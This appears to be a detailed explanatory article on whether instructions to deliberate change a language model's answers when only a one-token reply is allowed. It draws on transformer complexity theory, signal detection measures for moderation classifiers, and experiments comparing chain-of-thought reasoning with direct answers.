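# Do instructions to deliberate do anything when the output format forbids reasoning?

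## What an instruction can change when only one token comes out

A deliberation instruction is a request in a prompt for a language model to think carefully, check itself or weigh evidence before it answers. Developers sometimes pair it with an answer-only format, which allows the model to output only the answer. A moderation prompt, for example, might contain a user's message followed by: "Think twice and list the evidence that this message is harmful. Answer yes or no only." A model that follows the last sentence has nowhere to write the list. The request to think twice may still change its answers, which raises the questions of why they change and whether the new ones are better.

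Some real prompts ask a model to deliberate but allow it only a one-word answer. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, gives the model an article about Ada Lovelace and a question about her. It instructs the model to "consider whether you have sufficient information in the article" and then to answer with one word, True or False. One-word replies are cheap and fast, and other software can act on them without interpreting prose.

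### From the prompt to the first token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer brings in information from other positions and then transforms the result. The numbers the model computes are its activations, and one run through the stack is a forward pass. At the end of the pass, the model uses the activations at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. To get a second token, it appends the first to the text and runs the model again.

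Written reasoning, or chain of thought, depends on that repetition. Each token of reasoning becomes input for the later passes, so the model can build on a result it has already written. If the output is a single token, the model has no earlier output to build on.

The instruction can still affect a one-token answer because the activations of its tokens feed the position that produces the answer. The order of the prompt matters because information flows only forward through the text in most language models. An instruction placed before the message can affect how the model processes every word of the message, but if the instruction comes after, only its own tokens and those that follow can combine information from both.

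### How a format shuts out reasoning

The loosest method of restricting the output is to write something like "answer yes or no only" in the prompt, which the model can disobey. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that when a developer turns off that model's thinking mode, thinking tags can appear in the visible reply, and that telling the model not to reason makes this more likely. An experimenter who finds that "think twice" helped therefore has to check that the output contains no reasoning.

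Other methods act on the generation itself. A developer can cap the output at one token, but the cap doesn't change the token probabilities. If the most probable opening is "Let", as in "Let me consider", the reply is "Let" and contains no verdict. A developer can also use a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the reply, such as "Answer:", that the model must continue. This takes the model past the point where an explanation would normally begin. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists classification among the common uses of prefill, but Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefills, and the guide now recommends structured outputs or a tool with a fixed list of labels. Such features generally use constrained decoding, in which the software sets the probability of every token outside the permitted set to zero and rescales the rest.

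A developer can also ignore the generated word and use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as scores. In the OpenAI tutorial, the model assigns a probability of 97.23 percent to "Art" and 1.39 percent to "Sports" for a headline about a tennis champion who plays in a symphony orchestra. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a moderation platform that compares the probability of the first token, "safe" or "unsafe", with an adjustable threshold. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* gives the example of accepting a classification only when its probability exceeds 90 percent. These scores measure the model's certainty, so a label with a high score can still be wrong.

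When decoding is constrained to "yes" or "no", an instruction to deliberate can leave the answer dependent on a small share of the model's original probability. In an invented example, "think twice" makes the model likely to open with an explanation, so "Let" gets 90 percent of the probability, "yes" 6 percent and "no" 2 percent. The constraint discards every token except "yes" and "no" and rescales those two, so the system reports "yes" at 75 percent. It would take an experiment to tell whether these rescaled probabilities are as reliable as those of a model that was about to answer.

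A model may also reason at length before giving a short visible reply. Many current models write hidden reasoning first, and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models puts the amount at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If the token cap is tight, these models can reach it while still reasoning and return nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the setting "none", which turns reasoning off on other models. OpenAI lists classification among the common uses of "none" where it is available. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model provides token probabilities only at "none", so a developer who wants to use them as a score has to turn reasoning off.

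### Three routes from the instruction to the answer

The instruction to "think step by step" is best known for making the model write out steps. *Using GPT-5.4* relies on this effect when it advises developers who have set reasoning to "none" to encourage the model to "think" or outline its steps before answering. Its example is a question about how much gold it would take to coat the Statue of Liberty, and the model can write as much as it needs. An answer-only format prevents the model from writing out steps, so the advice does not apply.

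The instruction might instead help just by adding tokens. Ten more tokens in the prompt add ten positions, each with its own activations in every layer, and the final position can attend to all of them. If the model used these positions as working space, ten irrelevant tokens in the same place could help as much, so experimenters can use such tokens as a simple control. However, the extra positions are processed in parallel and the number of layers is fixed, so the longest chain of dependent steps within the pass stays the same length. An instruction that precedes the message also can't serve as working space for judging it in a model where information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, because the instruction's activations can't depend on the message.

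The remaining way an instruction can change the answer is through the meaning of its words. "List the evidence" could lead the model to give weight to details of the message that it would otherwise neglect. It could also just make "yes" more likely, because a request for evidence that a message is harmful suggests that there is some. "Think twice" could make "yes" less likely, since it often means "hold back". Counting altered answers cannot show whether the instruction changed how the model reads the message or only how readily it says yes, because either change would alter the answers.

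### Threshold and discrimination

A classifier's decision threshold is the score above which it outputs "yes" or "unsafe". Its discrimination is how well its scores separate harmful from harmless cases, whatever the threshold. For example, suppose a model gives four messages probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "harmful", and a system flags anything above 0.5. A cautious instruction then triples the odds of "harmful" for each message. The odds are the probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.43. Tripling those odds gives 1.29, or a probability of about 0.56, which is above the threshold.

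| Score before | Odds | Odds tripled | Score after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 27 | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.56 | no | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.25 | no | no |

The system now flags the third message, but the ranking of the four has not changed. The developer could have got the same verdicts without any instruction by lowering the threshold to 0.25. Some systems offer that control. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose.

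The new verdict corrects a false negative if the message is harmful and adds a false positive if it is harmless. Suppose that the messages at 0.9 and 0.3 are the harmful ones. Accuracy then rises from two out of four to three out of four, but discrimination does not improve. There are four ways to pair a harmful message with a harmless one, and the harmful message scores higher in three of them, both before and after the instruction. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will mistake the change for better judgement. To improve discrimination, the instruction would have to raise the score of the message at 0.3 above that of the message at 0.6.

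Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human perception, has standard measures for the two quantities. Let *H* be the share of harmful cases that the system flags and *FA* the share of harmless cases that it flags. Then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)  and  c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The criterion c describes the threshold, and a lower value means a greater readiness to flag. A system that catches 84 percent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. If a new prompt raises the rates to 93 and 31 percent, d′ is still about 2, and c has fallen to about −0.5.

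*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses these measures to test how 13 models respond to safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt. The average criterion was 0.302 with prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests and 0.553 with prompts that told it to answer directly, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in every model. Discrimination changed much less. The family closest to a deliberation instruction included prompts such as "Answer only when the evidence supports it", and its average d′ was slightly lower than that of the direct-answer family, 2.25 against 2.46. Most other differences in d′ between families were not statistically significant, and their direction varied from model to model. The result is indirect evidence for the one-token case, because the models replied in free text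 and the researchers counted refusals. The researchers also tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Stating the standard explicitly can have a very large effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), giving four safety-grading models a more lenient rubric flipped between 32 and 70.5 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99 percent of the flips went from unsafe to safe. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the same effect in code review. When told to "be conservative", the model may investigate just as thoroughly but report fewer of the bugs it finds, so its reports are more often right but cover fewer of the real bugs. A phrase like "think twice" sets no explicit standard, and its effect on the threshold is harder to predict.

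Real models do not always shift as evenly as in the table. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports how far manipulations meant to bias an answer moved its log-odds, where a shift of 1.1 triples the odds. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, and by nearly the same amount for every text. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, five of six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied considerably between texts. Uneven shifts can change the order of cases, but the manipulations still acted mainly on the criterion, and d′ stayed roughly constant.

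A yes/no format adds its own bias. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models, nearly all with reasoning off, whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation. Most of the models whose threshold the researchers could determine said yes too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question for 16 models ("Is using the tool a mistake?"). In four of them, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". The other twelve remained cautious after the researchers corrected for that preference. Dong and colleagues also shifted the threshold for saying yes in four models by training each to imitate a copy of itself with altered activations, and found no significant change in the models' ability to tell cases apart.

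Discrimination and criterion should be measured separately each time, because a setting that seems to change only the criterion may also change discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, affects only the criterion. Across 168,000 trials on three models, temperature affected discrimination as well.

### The claim that thinking requires output

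Anthropic once told developers categorically, in its guide *Let Claude think*, that "thinking cannot occur unless Claude is allowed to output its thought process." The guide added that Claude could not think privately and return only the answer. A later version repeated the point: "Without outputting its thought process, no thinking occurs!"

Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, describes a newer feature that lets developers receive the answer alone, and on many models the text of the thinking is hidden by default. The model still generates that thinking token by token, and Anthropic charges for it, so the older principle still holds. The guide still describes a single-pass answer as having "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". Developers cannot turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, but they can on Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the highest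 effort settings. Even with thinking on, a model may skip it for a request it treats as simple, and a yes/no moderation question could well be one.

Read literally, the old claim is about thinking, so an instruction to deliberate could still change the answer by other means. For example, it could shift the model's threshold for choosing one answer over another. That needs no intermediate steps, and nothing in the documentation rules it out. The claim would be in doubt if, with hidden reasoning off and only one token of output, a deliberation instruction improved the model's discrimination more than an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place.

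## What a transformer can compute before its first output token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from the stack of layers described above. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in a single forward pass, and these limits make the claim that a model cannot think without writing more precise. A pass can do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in which each depends on the one before.

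### Layers and dependent steps

In a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the same position or an earlier one. Layers 31 and above can use a result first computed in layer 30, but earlier layers cannot. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 sequential rounds of computation before its first output token, however long the prompt is.

When a transformer writes a token, the token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so the lower layers can use a result computed in the upper ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. In an 80-layer model, after 100 tokens of written reasoning, a chain of dependent steps can run through up to 101 passes, or 8,080 layers. However, a token holds far less information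 than the activations that produced it, because it is only one choice from the vocabulary.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, to state the limits exactly. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must run in sequence. A complexity class is the set of problems that circuits or computers of a certain kind can solve. In the table, "polynomially" means no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube.

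| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates, whose size grows polynomially | Does a forbidden word occur anywhere in the text? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that count their inputs and compare the count with a threshold | Are most of the bits 1? |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | What state is a simple machine in after a series of commands? |
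| L | A computer whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input length | Does a path connect two points in a network? |
| NL | The same computer, if it may also guess and needs only one guess to succeed | Does a path exist if the links run one way? |
| P | A computer whose running time grows polynomially | What is the solution of a system of linear equations? |

Each class contains the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰. They believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but haven't proved it.

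*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. It applies only to models that don't read their own earlier output, so it covers one-token answers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the limit to precision far higher than is practical. Li and colleagues instead fix the precision at a constant number of bits, with rounding after every addition, which is closer to how real hardware works. Under that assumption the limit tightens to AC⁰, so a transformer that answers at once can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

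These limits apply to exact solutions for inputs of growing length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might still solve a hard problem when the input is short. A model can also be right about most cases of a problem that it can't solve in general, and a classifier only needs to be right about the cases it is given.

### A chain of swaps and a count of warning signs

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and the prompt lists four swaps: first and third, third and fourth, second and fifth, fourth and second. The ball moves to the third position, then to the fourth, stays there during the next swap, and ends up in the second. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. If a model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step is easy because it requires only the last position and the next swap.

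A model that has to answer at once can save steps by merging neighboring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, and then merging the results in the same way. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. The general task of composing rearrangements of five objects belongs to NC¹ and is as hard as any problem in that class. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length.

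Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the chance rate for five options. Models that wrote out the intermediate rearrangements solved the task well. The researchers also trained models to predict the same intermediate results without letting them read those results as input. These models did worse than the ones that wrote out the steps, so the extra information in training can't account for the whole gain.

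A moderation rule might flag any message with at least three of ten warning signs, such as a threat or a home address. None of the ten checks depends on the result of another. If a few layers are enough to detect each sign, the model can detect all ten in the same layers and count them in a later one. Comparing a count with a threshold is the basic operation of TC⁰. Checking for a hundred signs would take more parallel computation but no more layers.

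"List the evidence, then decide" is a request for this kind of work, and a transformer could in principle do all of it before the first output token. Many moderation questions are probably more like the counting example than the cups example. An exception would be a message whose request is hidden behind a series of substitutions that the reader has to undo one after another.

### How much writing it takes

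The gain from written reasoning depends on its length relative to the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within L. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, which covers the cups. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified architecture to prove what the models can do, but the upper limits hold without those changes.

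Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a direct construction in which each token the transformer writes records the output of one gate. A transformer that writes *T* tokens can therefore simulate any circuit with *T* gates.

They also proved that a very short text adds nothing to the class of problems a transformer can solve. Ten tokens with two options each allow 1,024 different texts. A circuit can work through all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, which takes more gates but only a fixed amount of depth. In theory, then, a few stray words before a verdict add little power. They might still help a particular trained model, which doesn't have room for every computation the theory allows.

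### Which results rest on conjectures

The TC⁰ limit is proved, but the claim that a particular task lies outside TC⁰ depends on a conjecture. For the cups task, the conjecture is that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, and for linear equations, it is that P is larger than TC⁰.

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not these. Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which polynomials one can compute efficiently by addition and multiplication. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Open No More* (2026) and *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the same blog, report that OpenAI proved that random choices do not enlarge L. OpenAI also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the time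 needed to solve a standard logic puzzle, as the same blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) discusses. The theorems about transformers don't rely on that hypothesis.

Even a proof that TC⁰ equals NC¹ would leave part of the case standing. At constant precision the limit is AC⁰, and composing rearrangements of five objects is provably outside AC⁰. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, also found a limit that needs no conjecture. They considered a chain of functions in which each takes the result of the one before, and proved that a transformer with *L* layers cannot solve a chain of matching length if

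*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other positions), *d* the size of each head, *p* the precision in bits and *n* the length of the prompt.

The theorem applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit precision, the left side is 65,536. For a model with a single layer, the right side is the sixteenth root of *n*, so the prompt must exceed 10⁷⁷ tokens, and each further layer raises that figure. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) similarly objects that nobody knows whether the limit matters for prompts of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The study therefore sorted ordinary benchmarks by the depth they seem to require and compared direct answers with written reasoning. In one case, written reasoning lowered a Qwen model's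 score by 28.7 percentage points on a programming benchmark that the study had placed in L, where the theory suggests a gain. The drop remained after a check of how the answers had been extracted.

### What extra positions add

An instruction also lengthens the prompt, and theorists have studied the simplest version of this by appending blank tokens to the input. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers with a polynomial number of blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Each blank gives the model a place to work out one part of the problem. If a rule concerns pairs of words, for instance, the model can check each pair at a separate blank and then combine the results. The blanks don't add depth, so Merrill and Sabharwal had to run a block of layers repeatedly to get more.

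London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached the same class by letting the blanks stand for the gates and wires of a circuit. They proved that transformers with blanks can solve problems that those without can't at constant precision, but could not prove such a difference at logarithmic precision. They also showed that for any number of layers, some deeper transformer can solve problems that the shallower one can't, even if both have polynomially many blanks. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that these results hold for different types of attention and different widths, and that precision and depth are what matter.

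The proofs use far more extra tokens than an instruction adds. For a 500-token message, the construction for pairs would need 250,000 blanks, one for each ordered pair of tokens, including each token paired with itself. "Think twice before you answer" adds about six tokens. Those might help with some particular computation, but the theorems give no reason to expect it.

### Before the case or after it

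London and Kanade suspect that blanks help partly because information flows only forward through the text. Without blanks, only the last input token can see the whole input. In related work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a one-way model can imitate one in which every token sees every other, if the number of blanks after the input equals the input length times the number of layers.

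Whatever its wording, an instruction after the case adds token positions that can attend to the whole case. Most prompts already have a few such positions, because the format rule or the marker that opens the model's turn comes last. An instruction before the case adds none, so it can improve the answer only by changing how the model processes the case.

That effect could be large in principle. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes the description of a TC⁰ circuit as its instruction and runs that circuit correctly on an input. The wording of a prompt can thus determine which computation a single pass performs, without adding any depth. Their instructions specify every gate, whereas "think twice" doesn't specify anything to compute. "Check whether the message names a target and a time" comes closer to specifying a computation.

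Experiments with repeated prompts suggest that trained models benefit from processing the prompt twice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, a 2025 paper on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, compared single prompts with the same prompts repeated back to back, so that tokens in the second copy could draw on the entire first copy. When the models were told not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 tests and lost none. With reasoning on, it made little or no difference. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the gain by repeating only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. A repeated prompt supplies useful content as well as extra positions, so these results don't show that an arbitrary sentence in the same place would help.

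### Capacity and training

The theorems establish that suitable weights exist. They can't show that training finds those weights, or that a model that has learned to use extra positions for one task will also use them when instructed to "think twice".

London and Kanade's own experiment illustrates the gap. They trained two-layer transformers to say whether a string of 20 to 300 bits contained an odd number of 1s. The accuracy of models that answered immediately fell to chance by 100 bits. When the researchers let every token attend to the whole string, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and models with one blank per bit did better still. But all of these models were given hints during training. For those with blanks, the hints were the correct intermediate result at every blank. Without hints, no model beat chance at any length. Pfau and colleagues needed similar supervision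 to train models to use rows of dots.

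## Experiments that remove, move or forbid written reasoning

The theorems describe what a transformer could compute before its first output token. Experiments measure how much trained models' accuracy drops when they can't write out their reasoning. The drop depends mainly on the task, and is large in arithmetic but small or absent on many yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Models also often write out reasoning when the prompt forbids it, which can make an instruction to deliberate look more effective than it is.

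### What the written steps contribute

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of starting a GPT-3 model's reply. In one, the reply began with a phrase to be completed with the answer immediately, such as "The answer (arabic numerals) is". In the other, it began with "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning before it was prompted again for the answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps. On a task about tracking three objects through a series of swaps, much like the cups example, accuracy rose from 31.3 to 52.4 percent. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

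One of the largest apparent gains from step-by-step prompting had little to do with reasoning. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take a few unstated steps, such as whether a pear would sink in water, rose from 12.7 percent with direct prompting to 54.8 percent with the step-by-step prompt. Guessing would score far higher than 12.7 percent, which suggests that many of the direct replies contained no usable yes or no. When the researchers changed the closing phrase to "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3 percent and step-by-step answers scored 52.3 percent.

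Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put solved example problems in their prompts instead of an instruction. One version of the prompt gave only the answers to these problems, and the other also showed the worked steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the worked steps raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. On the simplest problems, which need a single operation, the model scored 94.1 percent with either prompt.

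Three variants of the examples tested which part of the written reasoning mattered. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In the second, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, and accuracy was about the same as without reasoning. Later experiments have revisited this result with other models. In the third, the examples gave the answer before the worked steps, and accuracy was again about the same as without reasoning.

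That third variant comes close to combining a deliberation instruction with an answer-only format. The prompt contained careful solutions, but the model had to answer before writing its own. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cited Wei's work as evidence against the idea that written reasoning helps by leading the model to imitate a more thoughtful person. However, the evidence comes from worked examples rather than instructions, and mostly from arithmetic, where a change in how readily the model says yes would not show.

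Lanham and colleagues gave eight multiple-choice tests to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question, and altered the samples before asking for the answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent and changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three science tests, it changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. Changed answers were not necessarily better. On LogiQA, a test of logic, cutting the reasoning short altered more answers than on any other test except AQuA, yet the full reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

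When the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there, the answers again changed most on AQuA and LogiQA. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and replacing it with dots was no more accurate than answering directly. The benefit on these tests therefore seems to come from the content of the steps.

Written reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, so a model can copy that answer without using the steps before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes two ways to test whether a model uses the steps or copies the answer. One deletes the final sentence and leaves the steps. The other keeps the correct steps and replaces only the stated answer with a wrong one. In their rewording test, Lanham and colleagues guarded against the same problem by rewording the beginning of the reasoning and letting the model write the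 rest.

In the same study, reasoning changed the answer less often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for a 13-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tests. A larger model can apparently reach more of its answers without writing anything first.

### Which tasks suffer

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,218 comparisons between written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and direct answers from 110 papers. Written reasoning improved average performance by 14.2 percentage points in symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a series of coin flips), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories combined, average performance was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without.

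Their own experiments, on 20 datasets and 14 models, showed the same division. The gain reached 66.9 percent on GSM8K, but there was little or none on tests of everyday knowledge, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, up to 95 percent of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The researchers tracked where the answer appeared in each reply to check that the direct answers came early.

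Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a problem into equations, from carrying it out. Written reasoning helped mainly with carrying it out, which fits the theory, since a calculation is a chain of dependent steps. Moderation questions resemble reading comprehension more than algebra, so accuracy on them would probably drop little without written reasoning. But written reasoning also helped on some tasks outside mathematics. One part of MMLU, for example, asks the model to judge two unrelated scenarios and pick the option that matches both verdicts. Written reasoning might similarly help with a moderation rule that has several conditions.

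The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts on 198 graduate-level science questions, running each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt was "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking", another was "Think step by step", and the default added no instruction or format rule. Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt improved on the direct one by 13.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The 4.4 percent gain for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant.

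Under the default prompt, most replies already contained some brief reasoning. Part of the advantage of "think step by step" over "answer directly" therefore arises because the direct prompt makes answers worse by suppressing this reasoning. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt with no format rule will probably help less than the published comparison suggests.

Written reasoning also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 17.2 percent, because it made occasional mistakes on questions it always got right without written reasoning. The step-by-step prompt improved the results of o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they reply, by only about 3 percent. Those models could reason under either prompt, so the comparison tests the prompt's wording more than the presence of reasoning.

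### How much fits into a direct answer

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge and other fields. They used prompts and output constraints to block reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs for the question, and found the time at which that chance is 50 percent. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study. It has doubled roughly every 373 days since GPT-2 in 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

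They also measured a question's difficulty by the number of tokens o3-mini needed to solve it with reasoning. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering, without written reasoning, questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Much of o3-mini's text may be restatement, checking, or work that a stronger model can do in parallel or recall from training, so this result does not mean that a forward pass contains 1,500 dependent steps.

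Both figures are rough. Some of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, and some benchmarks include factual questions that a model can answer from memory. But answering briefly without reasoning is unusual for a model whose training relies on reasoning, so better prompts might raise the results. The study ends with GPT-5.5 and doesn't cover the GPT-6 models. If the trend continues, the median projection is about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

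Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction. Many moderation judgements take a person less time. But the horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time, and a usable classifier has to be right far more often.

When models answer arithmetic problems directly, their accuracy falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, rewrote the GSM8K problems with new numbers and stories so that models could not rely on remembered answers, then tested Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B with the request "Please only provide the final answer". Accuracy was around 70 percent on two-step problems and fell by more than 40 points on longer ones. When a prefill forced an immediate answer, both models solved fewer than 10 percent of the six-step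 problems.

Tang and colleagues also turned the problems into multiple-choice questions and presented each with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The models' performance was steady across the orders unless they were asked for a bare answer. Then they chose option B far too often, and their accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer. When they couldn't calculate, they were apparently guessing much of the time, with a preference for one label.

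### When the answer field comes first

Developers often ask for replies in JSON, which puts each part of a reply in a named field. A reply might have one field for reasoning and another for the verdict. The model writes the fields in order, so the reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that format restrictions generally lowered performance on reasoning tasks, and that stricter ones usually lowered it more. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, than when the prompt merely described the format. Every JSON-mode reply put the answer before the reason, so the model was in effect answering directly. Wei and colleagues had found no gain from that order.

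In *Say What You Mean*, a reply on the blog of the structured-output software company .txt, Kurt called the paper's claims "very serious accusations" and disputed that the paper's evaluations supported them. The paper's results partly support each side. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 percent on the letter task in free text, 76.0 percent in JSON mode, and 86.1 percent with a newer feature that makes the reply follow a developer's schema. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7 percent with the newer feature and 94.6 percent in free text, a difference smaller than the variation between prompts. The largest drop in the paper was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 87 to 23 percent on GSM8K when the prompt specified the JSON fields. About 60 percent of that model's JSON replies to GSM8K problems contained parsing errors, so malformed output probably explains much of the drop.

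Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did about as well as free text on classification tasks, and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents some errors in choosing among them.

Newer experiments suggest that the large losses come mainly from a lack of room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. The model solved 60 percent with free written reasoning and 51 percent in JSON mode, where it could still reason, but the difference was not significant. It solved 34 percent when it had to fill in a long, partly redundant list of fields. When forced to submit the answer through a function call, it wrote no visible reasoning and solved 10 percent.

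A format can also add reasoning. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports a few cases where structured output raised accuracy on logic puzzles. In free text, 16 percent of the replies from olmo3.1-32b were guesses with no reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented them. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software enforces the structure.

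Instructions elsewhere in a prompt can move the conclusion back ahead of the reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) examines a reasoning template that worked well alone but less well inside a production prompt, and attributes the difference to rules in the longer prompt to state the conclusion first.

### How often models reason anyway

Tang and colleagues tried several ways of asking for only the answer to their rewritten math problems. Qwen scored 39 percent and Llama 87 percent when told "Answer directly, no thinking required". When told "Please only provide the final answer", Qwen scored 38 percent and Llama 46 percent. The researchers read Llama's replies and found that it sometimes ignored such requests and wrote out the steps. This probably explains most of its 87 percent, since the two models scored almost equally when they were free to reason.

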